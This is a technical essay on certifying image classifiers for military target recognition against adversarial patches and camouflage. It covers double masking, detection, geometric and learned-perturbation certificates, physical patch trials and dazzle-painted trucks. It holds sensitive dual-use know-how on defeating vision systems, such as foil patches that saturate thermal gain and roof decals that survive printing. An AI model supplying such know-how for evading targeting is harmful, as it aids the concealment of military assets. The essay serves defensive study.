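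The usual perturbation set for patches contains every image that differs from the original only inside one square of a stated size, where the pixels may take any value. A 32×32 square has 193² = 37,249 possible positions in a 224×224 image, and the certificate must cover them all. It also covers every ink, pattern, brightness and viewing angle, as long as the change stays inside the square. It therefore needs no model of paint or light, whereas a certificate for reflectors would need a model of how they scatter radar pulses.

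### Double masking

Early patch certificates restricted which classifiers could be used. Some used interval bounds, which worked only for small networks and low-resolution images. Others limited how much of the image each internal feature could depend on. A patch could then corrupt only a few features, but accuracy on ImageNet reached only about 55%. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) works with any image classifier. It blanks out different parts of the image and compares the labels the classifier gives to the resulting images.

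The defender first chooses a set of square masks so that any allowed patch lies completely under at least one. If neighboring masks are *s* pixels apart and the patch is *p* pixels wide, a mask width of *p* + *s* − 1 pixels is enough. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, six mask positions along each side require a spacing of 33 pixels and a width of 64 pixels. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 along each side, which gives 36 masks. Each hides about 8% of the image.

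To label an image, the program then does the following:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks separately.
2. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, find the majority label and list the masks that gave a different one.
4. Keep one of these dissenting masks in place and add each of the 36 masks on top of it in turn. If all the resulting labels match the dissenting label, return it. If not, try the next dissenting mask.
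5. If no dissenting mask passes, return the majority label.

The program can therefore return a label that the classifier outputs under only one mask. Suppose a patch on a T-72 makes the classifier output "BMP-2" under 35 masks and "T-72" under the only mask that hides the patch. Adding a second mask to that one should not change the label, because the patch is already hidden, so the program returns "T-72".

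Xiang and colleagues define two-mask correctness as the classifier labeling the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs in which both masks are the same. If this condition holds, no allowed patch can make the program return a wrong label.

For the proof, let M be a mask that hides the patch completely. The patched image and the clean image differ only under M, so they become identical once M is in place. The program can return a label at three steps:

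- At step 2, all the labels agree. The label under M is correct, because it is the clean image's label under one mask. The shared label is therefore correct.
- At step 4, suppose a dissenting mask D gave a wrong label. One of the masks added on top of D is M, and the image under D and M is the clean image under two masks, which the classifier labels correctly. The labels under D do not all match the wrong one, so the program rejects it.
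- At step 5, suppose the majority label is wrong. M gave the correct label, so M is a dissenting mask. Any mask added on top of M leaves the clean image under two masks, so every label is correct and they all agree. The program would already have returned the correct label at step 4.

Certifying one test image takes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 runs of the classifier, one for each distinct pair. If any run gives the wrong label, the image is not certified, although the defense may still work on it.

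With a vision transformer, the method labeled 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Hu and colleagues' two-billion-parameter network certified only 41.2% of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, a change about 200 times smaller than the patch in the calculation above. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but it shows that large changes can be easier to certify against than tiny ones. A mask can cover all the pixels that a patch controls, but it can't remove an attack that alters every pixel slightly.

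### Recovery and detection

Double masking provides certified recovery, meaning that the system returns the correct label despite the patch. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee that the system either returns the correct label or raises an alarm.

Detection needs only one round of masks. The system classifies the whole image, classifies it again under each mask, and raises an alarm if any label differs. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every individual mask, any patch that causes a wrong label will trigger the alarm, because the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label. Checking this condition requires 36 masked images instead of 666, and each hides less of the object, so more images pass.

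*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended this to images whose labels disagree under different masks even without a patch. Its method, HiCert, allows a wrong label under a mask if the classifier's confidence in it is low, and makes up for this by raising an alarm whenever confidence is low. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, it cut the gap between ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 0.1. It can also certify an image that the classifier mislabels, because the certificate guarantees only that any harmful patched version will raise an alarm.

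Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can make a detection system raise alarms constantly, which is a serious problem for a driverless car with nobody to take over. The objection is weaker in target recognition, where a person usually reads the report. A patch that sets off an alarm is also poor camouflage, since it directs an analyst to the vehicle. An opponent might do better to scatter cheap printed sheets over rubble and civilian cars until the analysts stop looking.

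Another difficulty is that the two-mask test is defined on a clean image with a known label, while an image from the field may already contain a patch and has no known label. A system could run the test on the image it receives and check that the labels under all pairs of masks match the label of the unmasked image. If the image passes, double masking gives the same label to every image that differs from it by one patch of the allowed size. As with a norm certificate, this set includes the original image if someone added such a patch, so the original and the received image get the same label.

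However, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that the test always fails when a patch has changed the classifier's label for a previously certifiable image. The mask that hides the patch restores the old label, which breaks the agreement the test requires. Double masking then returns the correct label but cannot certify it. Their own method applies up to four masks at once and reached 35.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide.

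### CertMask's higher score

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for double masking. CertMask uses one round of masks, placed so that six of them cover each possible patch. If the labels for the masked images disagree, the program returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none.

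The theorems in *CertMask* prove that the masks cover the patch six times, but not that the vote returns the correct label, and it can return the wrong one. By the paper's formula, a 2% patch and 48-pixel masks require 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, of which 1,170 leave at least part of the patch visible. Suppose the patch is on a T-72, and the classifier answers "T-72" under the six masks that cover the patch and one of the others, but "BMP-2" under the remaining 1,169. "T-72" then has seven votes. No label has exactly six, so the program returns "BMP-2".

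It may be impossible to build a patch that steers a real network so precisely, but a certificate has to rule one out. As shown above, being correct under each mask on its own is enough for certified detection. Of the two recovery figures, 62.1% and 75.5%, only the first has a complete proof. Using "one round" also saves less computation than it might seem, since double masking with 36 masks needs at most 666 distinct runs.

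### When a mask hides what matters

ImageNet photographs usually show a large object with many distinguishing features, so a classifier can often recognize the object when part of it is hidden. This is harder with traffic signs. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested double masking on 2,000 German road-sign images in 43 classes. They allowed a patch covering 2.4% of the image and used 36 masks.

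| Network | Training | Accuracy with the defense, no patch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, 32×32 images | Ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% |
| Small convolutional network, 32×32 images | With masks | 93.2% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50, 128×128 images | Ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50, 128×128 images | With masks | 93.7% | 60.0% |

The ordinary networks failed because one mask could hide the digits or symbol in the middle of the sign. The small network misclassified about 3% of signs with a mask at the border, but between 50% and 59% with each of the four central masks. It was certified on none of the 651 speed-limit signs, since 30, 50 and 80 signs look the same without their digits.

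Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images covered with random pairs of the same masks, choosing central masks more often. The masks and the certification test stayed the same, so the proof still applies. The team trained each network only once per setting, and all the patches were digital.

The result is encouraging for target recognition, because a classifier trained in the ordinary way may do much better after a few hours of retraining. It also indicates that the 62.1% from ImageNet does not carry over to images in which a small feature decides the class.

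### A tank in a 32×32 chip

Suppose an aerial camera with 0.3-meter pixels looks straight down at a tank about 7 meters long and 3.6 meters wide. The tank covers 23×12 pixels, or 276, in the middle of a 32×32 target chip. With six mask positions along each side, the rule for mask width gives these figures:

| Patch width | Patch in pixels | Mask in pixels | Share of tank that one mask can hide | Share of tank that two masks can hide |
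|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 5×5 | 9×9 | 29% | 59% |
| 2 m | 7×7 | 11×11 | 44% | 84% |
| 3 m | 10×10 | 13×13 | 52% | 92% |

*The object must be recognizable under the masks.* For the 1.5-meter patch, the classifier must distinguish a T-72 from other tanks when the masks are in the worst position and hide 59% of it. This may be possible after training with masks. For the 3-meter patch, only a single row of pixels along one side would remain visible. Using more mask positions would allow smaller masks, but each mask must be at least as large as the patch, and two 10×10 masks can still hide 72% of the tank.

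The test could also succeed because the classifier relies on the ground around the vehicle. In Shaya's experiment on MSTAR, a network shown only a frame of ground identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time. Training with masks on such a dataset would strongly favor learning the ground, and the certificates would hold because the masks leave most of it visible. They would be valid for the test images but useless at another site. Anyone reporting patch certificates for a target dataset should also report how often the classifier is correct when the whole vehicle is hidden.

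The assumption that there is only one patch suits a sticker on a road sign, but an army can print several. Double masking extends to two patches, but Zhou and colleagues explain in *MRCert* that recovery then requires applying four masks at a time. With 36 masks, that means 82,251 combinations instead of the 666 needed for one patch. Four 9×9 masks can also hide 78% of the tank.

*The defender knows the largest patch size.* The vehicle's flat surfaces limit the size of a patch, but that limit can be large. A truck's cargo cover could carry a pattern several meters long, and the masks would have to hide most of the truck to cover it. No masking method can help if an opponent covers the whole vehicle, which is camouflage rather than a patch.

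*The patch is square or has another shape that the defender planned for.* Xiang and colleagues also consider sets of rectangles. Some real layouts are harder, such as three long strips on the ground around a car, because any single rectangle that hides all three also hides the car.

The proof assumes that the patch leaves the rest of the image unchanged. A 1.5-meter patch is five pixels wide only if it lines up with the pixel grid. Otherwise it touches a sixth, and lens blur spreads it further. The defender can allow for this by making the masks a pixel or two wider. Automatic contrast adjustment is a bigger problem. If the software scales each chip by its brightest and darkest pixels, a very bright patch changes the values of all the other pixels, and the proof no longer applies. To avoid this, the defender can use a fixed scale, or apply the masks before scaling and scale each masked copy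 separately.

### Detectors and scenes with several objects

Many patches are meant to stop the detector from finding the vehicle at all, in which case a classifier's certificate does not help.

The masking argument can be adapted by running the detector on every masked copy of the scene and keeping every object found in any copy. If the detector finds a tank in the clean scene under each single mask, no single patch of the allowed size can hide it, because one of the masks covers the patch completely. The drawback is false alarms, since a false object that the patch creates in any one copy is kept. The mask must also leave enough of the tank visible, which is hard when the patch is on the tank itself and easier when it is on the ground beside it.

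Jacob and colleagues note that certified defenses exist for both single-label classification and object detection. Their PatchDEMUX addresses a task between the two, in which a network lists every kind of object in an image without locating any of them. It treats each kind as a separate yes-or-no question and applies double masking to each. On MS-COCO, a benchmark of everyday scenes, average precision (a score that combines how many objects the network finds with how many of its reports are right) was 85.3% without a patch, and the certified minimum was 44.9%. On the simpler PASCAL VOC benchmark, the figures were 92.6% and 56.0%. A military version could report that a scene contains a tank, but not where the tank is.

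### Patches on aircraft and cars

A patch certificate covers any pattern inside the square, including patterns that no printer could produce. If printing and distance remove most of a patch's effect, the certificate protects against a mostly theoretical threat.

Much of the early evidence came from digital tests. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) designed patches to hide aircraft from the detector YOLOv2 in aerial and satellite images. Covering part of an aircraft with any pattern makes it harder to detect, so they compared each patch with random noise of the same size. They used YOLOv2's detections on the unpatched images as ground truth.

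| Patch width and height, relative to the box around the aircraft | Position | Average precision with random noise | Average precision with adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | On the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| 10% | On the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| 20% | Beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The smaller patch covers 1% of the box, so its effect comes from the pattern. Adhikari and colleagues had not put a printed patch on an aircraft, but they expected one to work about as well. They also cite an earlier digital attack by Aurdal and colleagues that made a classifier label a naval vessel as civilian, which is closer to misidentification than to hiding. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022) later reported that its patches for aircraft also fooled detectors in scaled-down physical trials.

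*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares digital and printed patches in two designs. One is a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 meters on a car's roof, and the other is three strips, each 3.2 meters long, on the ground around the car. The physical images were taken from a building about 40 meters high and a drone at about 60 meters. The paper measures the detector's confidence that an object is present.

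| Patch | Fall in confidence, digital | Fall in confidence, printed, from the building |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 73% | 66–80% |
| Around the car | 86% | 25–57% |

The roof patch kept almost its full effect, while the strips lost at least a third of theirs, and in some cases two thirds or more. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on precise placement relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. Seen from the drone, the roof patch lowered confidence by 25% to 79%.

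The digital and printed measures are calculated slightly differently. The table of printed results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may come from that study. The printed tests had no control. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered confidence by 29%, so part of the 66–80% is probably due to covering the roof.

### Limits set by ink and altitude

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured the colors one printer could reproduce by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colors. The printed colors were on average 46% less vivid than the requested ones. They then designed 2-meter roof decals for simulated vehicles, once with the measured colors and once with an idealized set.

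Restricting the decals to printable colors did not reliably weaken them, so the limits of printing offer little defense. Across three repeated runs, the printable decals were clearly stronger against three of six networks that label every pixel of an image, and weaker against two of four detectors.

Altitude mattered far more. Against one of the pixel-labeling networks, the printable decal succeeded on 69.1% of vehicles seen from nearly overhead at 19–30 meters, but on 3.6% at 50–63 meters. From higher up, each pixel covers more ground and averages out the pattern's fine detail. The success rate also fell with camera angle, from 28.9% when the camera pointed almost vertically downward to zero when it pointed more than 60° away from vertical.

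Attacks also become less effective when the attacker doesn't know the exact scene in advance. An unrestricted decal that Shrestha and colleagues designed for a single frame erased 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal, while a decal that had to work on every vehicle and from every height erased 6.5%. Lemeire and colleagues found a similar drop for simulated radar reflectors when the viewing angle was unknown.

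The decals hardly affected detectors, even in simulation. They made detectors miss 2.9% to 6.8% of vehicles, but an ordinary design of the same size made them miss 1.1% to 4.9%. The adversarial pattern itself added at most 2.6 percentage points.

For the physical test, the team stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that matched the simulated altitudes. None of the 21 attempts in that range hid a vehicle from the detector. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is below 13.3% with 95% confidence. The simulated rate was 12.1%, and at that rate all 21 attempts would still fail about 7% of the time, so the test cannot show that printing made any difference. The photographs also came from only seven camera positions, and counting each position as one attempt raises the upper limit to about 35%.

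How much of a patch's digital effect survives therefore depends on which effect is meant. A patch on a car roof seems to keep most of its ability to lower one detector's confidence at 40 meters. In the test with die-cast models, average confidence fell by only 0.024, nearly all of it from one camera position, but the decals had little effect on detectors to begin with. Patches on the ground lose more of their effect than patches on the vehicle, and all patches probably lose most of it at the heights where many reconnaissance aircraft fly. None of these trials used a military vehicle or tested whether a printed patch makes a classifier name the wrong model. They give little reason to assume that such a patch would fail, especially against a low-flying drone.

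### Patches for thermal cameras

The trials with roof patches and decals used ordinary cameras, and their results do not apply to thermal cameras. Ink changes how a surface reflects visible light but has little effect on how readily it emits heat, so a printed pattern may almost vanish in a thermal image. A thermal patch needs materials with different emissivities, such as bare foil beside matte paint, or parts at different temperatures, such as heaters and insulation.

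Foil can produce a very strong contrast with paint. Suppose a hull at 27 °C faces a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −23 °C. Foil with an emissivity of 0.1 emits 10% of what a perfect emitter at 27 °C would and reflects 90% of the sky's radiation. Because total radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, the foil appears to be at about −17 °C, while paint with an emissivity of 0.95 appears to be at about 25 °C. The 42 °C difference exceeds the 30 °C span assumed earlier for an infrared image. Under cloud that radiates like a surface at 12 °C, the difference shrinks to about 13 °C. A real camera detects only part of the infrared spectrum, so its readings would differ somewhat.

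A thermal patch designed for one sky may fail under another, which makes such patches harder to design. The weather does not affect a masking certificate in this way, because the certificate allows any values inside the square. The certificate is more vulnerable to the camera's automatic gain, which adjusts the temperature span to the scene. A sheet of foil 40 °C colder than its surroundings can stretch that span and push the hull, the wheels and the ground into a narrow band of gray. This changes the whole chip, so no mask can remove the effect.

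## Camouflage and changes in a target's appearance

Camouflage changes the appearance of the whole vehicle, so masking part of the image leaves no unaltered part of the vehicle for a classifier to rely on. Armies can use a net in the colors of the ground to hide a truck from the prescreener, or canvas over a frame to give a tank the outline of a truck so that the classifier labels it as one. High-contrast paint leaves the vehicle in full view but makes it look unlike anything in the training images. A classifier with a fixed list of labels must then pick one of them, or abstain if its confidence is low.

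### Russia's striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks painted in black-and-white or green-and-white patterns began to appear on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, describes two designs on Ural and KAMAZ trucks: zebra-like stripes and leaf-like swirls. Both cover most of the outside of the truck, including the wheels and tires. They resemble the "dazzle" paint that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

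Russia probably painted zebra stripes on its military trucks to confuse drone software. Ukraine had stepped up its drone strikes on Russian supply routes, partly with the US-made Hornet. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), the Hornet's onboard system can pick out targets, which an operator then confirms or changes.

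Experts mostly explain the paint in terms of training data. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy pointed out that Russian vehicles tend to share the same camouflage and markings, so a network learns those along with the vehicles' shapes. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the classifier trained on.

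The change is also very large by the distance measures used for certificates. If a truck covers 300 pixels of a color image and the stripes change half of them by 0.5 in each color channel, the ℓ2 distance is 0.5 × √450 ≈ 10.6. The largest certified radius reported earlier for photographs was 3.

Nobody has published evidence that the zebra paint on Russian vehicles works. United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, as saying that the paint would not prevent strikes "in any way". He gave no figures and has an obvious incentive to dismiss the paint. A Russian military blogger, who has the opposite incentive, also doubted that it would affect modern drones.

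The best support for the idea comes from an earlier case. In 2023, Russia began laying old tires on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane with tires on its wings. Moore's statement is informed, but it includes no error rates, and recognizing an aircraft from above is a different problem from recognizing a truck.

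A useful trial would be to fly the same drone software over two trucks of the same model, one striped and one plain, at several heights and in different light. Even a large drop in the classifier's accuracy might not protect the striped truck, because the stripes make it conspicuous to any human watching the video. Newdick adds that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

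### Mud, added armor and engine heat

Vehicles also change appearance for reasons unrelated to image recognition. Mud covers markings and reduces the contrast between parts. In Ukraine, crews have added logs, nets, spikes and metal cages to protect against drones and other weapons, and some tanks now carry so much plating that soldiers call them "turtle tanks". Newdick gives no measurements of how these additions affect recognition software. For some sensors, the additions probably matter more than paint because they change the vehicle's outline. On radar, a metal cage adds many scatterers at once, and a proof looked impractical for as few as three scatterers.

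Paint has less effect in infrared. In *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (Modern Ghana, 2026, reprinted from France 24), Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, argues that dazzle paint would offer very little protection against thermal sensors, which detect heat from the engine and body. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense institute, is more cautious. He says much depends on how a drone combines its two cameras and on whether the paint itself reduces the truck's heat signature.

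Marijan is probably right at night and under thick cloud. In sunshine, the stripes may show up in a thermal image too, because white paint absorbs less sunlight than dark green. Suppose the green paint absorbs 90% of sunlight and the dusty white paint 40%, the sun delivers 600 watts per square meter, and the metal loses 25 watts per square meter for each degree it is warmer than the air. The white stripes would then be about 0.5 × 600 / 25 = 12 °C cooler than the green ones. This difference is 0.4 on the 30 °C scale used earlier, far more than an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (about 0.03).

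Engine heat varies without any effort by the opponent. The hood of a truck that has just stopped may be 20 °C warmer than that of one parked overnight. A classifier that relies on a hot hood to recognize trucks can therefore fail on a cold one, and a crew can exploit this by switching off the engine or insulating the hood.

### Why no certificate covers camouflage as such

The case against certifying camouflage rests on two premises:

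1. A certificate covers a set of images, and someone must define that set in mathematics before a program can check it.
2. No agreed definition exists for the set of images that camouflage can produce.

It follows that no certificate covers camouflage as such. A proof can cover only some narrower set that someone has written down.

The first premise is true by the definition of a certificate. The second is too strong as stated, because we can easily define one such set by letting every pixel on the vehicle take any value. This set covers every paint scheme, along with mud and any net that stays within the vehicle's outline. But it also includes an image in which grass has replaced the whole vehicle. If a T-72 and a BMP-2 are imaged separately on the same spot in the same field, both of their sets contain the image of the empty field. No classifier can then be certified correct on both chips,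 just as with two overlapping norm balls.

A more accurate second premise is that nobody has defined a set that includes the camouflage an opponent is likely to use and excludes images in which the vehicle is no longer recognizable. This seems true, and it is hard to see how that could change while armies keep inventing patterns. A list of all known patterns is a well-defined set, but an opponent can use a new pattern that isn't on it.

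Even simple norm limits can allow images that the limits' designers did not intend to include. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examines the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found for networks that classify digits and small photographs. In some, the altered image really did resemble the new label, such as a 0 that now looked like a 6. The paper's hand-checked counts for one digit network imply that 79 of 695 counterexamples (11%) were of this kind, although the paper gives the rate as 12.86%. For one CIFAR-10 network, the counts give 35 of 615 (6%).

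Afzal and colleagues don't count these as real errors, which is reasonable for handwriting. In target recognition, however, a T-72 that looks exactly like a truck is still a T-72, and calling it a truck is a misidentification, even if an understandable one.

The natural reply is that engineers can write down useful parts of the problem, and researchers have done so for years. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) describes a general tool for image changes that a few continuous parameters control. *DeepCert* (2021) encodes real-world changes at a strength from 0 to 1 and measures how accuracy falls as the strength rises. Several changes to a vehicle fit this approach:

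- **Engine heat:** The altered image is *x* + *a*·*m*, where *m* is a map of how strongly the engine warms each pixel and *a* is the amount of warming. On the 30 °C scale, letting *a* run from 0 to 0.67 covers everything from a cold hood to one 20 °C warmer.
- **Mud:** Each vehicle pixel becomes (1 − *t*)·*x* + *t*·*b*, where *b* is the brightness of mud and *t* is the share of the surface it covers.
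- **Regular stripes:** Four numbers give the width, angle, position and contrast of the stripes.

The first two are linear in a single number when *m* and *b* are fixed, so an extra layer like the one for brightness in the Airbus study could represent them. Stripes are harder to represent because their edges move across pixels as the width or angle changes.

The reply is right that certificates can cover some changes in appearance that are far too large for a norm ball. The conclusion still holds, because proofs for individual changes do not together cover camouflage. A proof for regular stripes would not cover the swirls that appeared on trucks the same week. Separate proofs for mud and engine heat do not cover a truck that is both muddy and warm. That case requires a joint proof over both variables.

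### Certificates for rotation, scaling and shear

Geometric changes are the best-developed example of this approach. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced DeepG, which certifies a classifier over every rotation, shift, scaling or shear in a stated range. (A shear slants an image, turning a square into a parallelogram.)

Suppose the program rotates an image by an angle φ. To find the new value of a pixel, it undoes the rotation to find the matching point in the original image. That point usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest. As φ varies, the pixel's value follows a curve, and DeepG encloses the curve between two straight lines. For the lower line of one pixel in a handwritten digit, with φ between 0 and 45° (0.785 radians), it works as follows:

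1. *Fit a line to samples.* At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The line that stays below all five with the smallest average gap is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
2. *Bound the error.* The curve may dip below this line at angles that the program did not sample. There is a limit to how fast the gap between curve and line can change, so the gap at the middle of a short interval of angles bounds the gap across the whole interval. The program keeps dividing intervals until the bound is accurate to 0.02, and finds a dip of about 0.08.
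3. *Lower the line.* Subtracting both numbers gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is below the curve at every angle in the range.

The program finds an upper line in the same way, repeats this for every pixel, and passes the lines to an ordinary certifier. Because all the lines depend on the same φ, the certifier keeps some information about how the pixels change together. For rotations of up to 10° in either direction, Balunović and colleagues certified 87.8% of the CIFAR-10 images that their network had classified correctly, compared with 28.4% using plain interval bounds. Attacks succeeded on another 10.8%, leaving 1.4% undecided.

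DeepG was slow because it ran an optimization for each pixel. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, replaces the slow steps with direct formulas. The best line in step 1 must touch at least one sample, since otherwise the program could raise it and narrow the gap. The paper's tool, Super-DeepG, therefore computes the best line through each sample and keeps the best of those. For step 2, it cuts the range into many equal pieces at the start, so that a graphics processor can handle every piece and every pixel at once.

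| Change | Test images | Accuracy | Certified, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | Seconds per image, DeepG | Seconds per image, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, ±30° | MNIST | 98% | 98% | 98% | 211 | 0.40 |
| Rotation, ±10° | CIFAR-10 | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,390 | 7.6 |
| Scaling, ±1% | CIFAR-10 | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248 | 0.83 |
| Shear, ±2% | CIFAR-10 | 72% | 69% | 69% | 278 | 0.71 |

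Each test used 100 images, and the certified share is out of all 100. Part of the speedup is due to hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) calls this kind of proof intrinsically much harder than one for a norm ball, because the pixels vary so nonlinearly. Yet the certified share for ±10° is well above the 35.8% that the best ReLU network reaches on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, even though a 10° turn moves a point that is 12 pixels from the center by about two pixels. As with brightness in the Airbus study, the whole set depends on one number, here the angle, so the program can divide the range into pieces and prove each separately. On MNIST at ±30°, Super-DeepG certified 86% of images with pieces of 6° and 98% with pieces of 1°.

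Certifying robustness to several changes at once is much harder. On MNIST, Balunović and colleagues certified 87.8% of correctly classified images for rotations of ±30°, but only 34.0% when they combined rotations of up to ±5° with small changes in scale, contrast and brightness. Their attacks failed on every image, so the network may well be robust on the images they could not certify.

Larger photographs remain difficult too. On TinyImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of ±5° on a network without special training. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) presents a verifier fast enough to use during training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with this verifier had 80.5% accuracy, and the verifier certified 63.2% of images for rotations of ±10°. On a network without that training, the verifier certified at most 23%,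 compared with 65% for Super-DeepG.

All these proofs depend on the formula used to produce the altered image. For a camera looking straight down, rotating the image is a fair model of a truck turning on the ground, except that the shadow and the sunlit side do not turn with the truck. The formula also fills the corners of the rotated image with black, where a real image would show ground. Rotation is a poor model for radar images, because a vehicle that turns presents different scatterers to the radar. Scaling the image models a change in the camera's height, and scaling by ±1% corresponds to a change of about 10 meters at a height of 1,000 meters.

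A certificate around a photograph of a plain green truck also covers only that truck at nearby angles, not the same truck with stripes.

### Structural changes and camera motion

Super-DeepG attaches its formula to the front of the network as an extra layer. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Duong, Le and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to a broader group of changes, in which pixels change together according to a linear rule. The rule may be the same everywhere in the image, as in a blur that replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbors, or it may vary with position, as in shading that darkens one side more than the other. The paper's tool, VeriS, turns the rule into a small network and joins it to the classifier, and existing certifiers can then check the combined network.

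The proof covers every change that the rule allows. A linear rule could describe haze, defocus or an even coat of dust. It could also describe a camouflage net if engineers measured how much light the net lets through and treated the net's color as fixed, though the rule would not fit a net with folds or gaps. VeriS verified 78% of 5,508 problems, but these included audio and health care as well as images, so the figure is a poor guide to its performance on vehicles.

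Camera motion requires a different formula. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives the pixel values directly from the camera's position and direction, then bounds them with straight lines, much as DeepG does. A homography is the mapping between two views of the same flat surface. The method's main case study is a runway classifier, in which it revealed weaknesses to camera motion.

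Unlike a runway, a tank is not flat. If a drone 100 meters up moves 20 meters sideways, the top of a tank 2.2 meters high appears to shift relative to the ground by 20 × 2.2 / 97.8 ≈ 0.45 meters, or 1.5 pixels if each pixel covers 0.3 meters. A homography fitted to the ground does not account for that shift or for any side of the tank that comes into view. From 1,000 meters up, the same movement shifts the top by only 4 centimeters, so treating the scene as flat introduces little error. The proof would therefore suit a high-flying aircraft better than the low-flying drones that the striped paint is apparently meant to fool.

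### Learning the perturbation set from examples

Engineers can try to learn a model of changes that nobody can write as a formula. For camouflage, they could train an image generator *G* on photographs of the same vehicles with and without it. Given a plain image *x* and a short list of numbers *z*, the generator would produce an image of that vehicle in a camouflage pattern that depends on *z*. The perturbation set would then be every *G*(*x*, *z*) with ‖*z*‖ ≤ *r*. Since the generator is also a neural network, a certifier could treat it and the classifier as a single network with *z* as its input. Randomized smoothing could also certify this combined network by adding noise to *z*.

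*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes manifold smoothing, which has a related aim. It varies the image along a lower-dimensional surface of meaningful changes instead of adding noise to every pixel independently. In one test, a network labeled each pixel in photographs of faces as part of the eyes, lips, hair and so on. With σ = 0.5, manifold smoothing gave a certified pixel accuracy of 84.27%, compared with 26.87% for ordinary smoothing. The gap may be a poor measure of relative robustness, because noise of the same nominal strength probably alters an image less when it acts in fewer directions. No one appears to have tried the method on military vehicles.

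The usefulness of a proof over a learned set depends on the generator that defines the set. The proof does not cover patterns the generator cannot produce, and a generator trained before May 2026 would have been unlikely to produce zebra stripes on a truck. The generator may also produce patterns that no crew could paint, or change the vehicle into a different model. A good classifier would then be rejected for failing on images that will never occur. The radius *r* also has no physical unit, so it cannot be compared with a physical measurement of a vehicle's paint.

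Engineers can test for gaps in the set by photographing real camouflage that the generator has not seen, searching for the *z* that reproduces each photograph most closely, and measuring the remaining distance *e*. A certificate that also allows a norm change of *e* around every generated image would then cover those photographs. If 60 photographs all fell within the allowance, engineers could say with 95% confidence that less than about 5% of camouflage from the same source falls outside it. The bound does not apply to patterns from other sources, and an opponent who knows about the test will look for one of those.

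### Retraining on new patterns

The usual response to new camouflage is to photograph it and retrain the classifier, which can restore accuracy on that pattern. A certificate cannot restore accuracy, because it guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same within a specified range of input changes, even if that answer is wrong.

But retraining takes time, and its benefit may be brief. In UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Humphreys estimates that a classifier would need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, and that the Russians could then change the paint and start the cycle again. Simulated images could shorten the delay. Marijan also warns that a system trained too heavily on one pattern may start to flag similar ones, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle.

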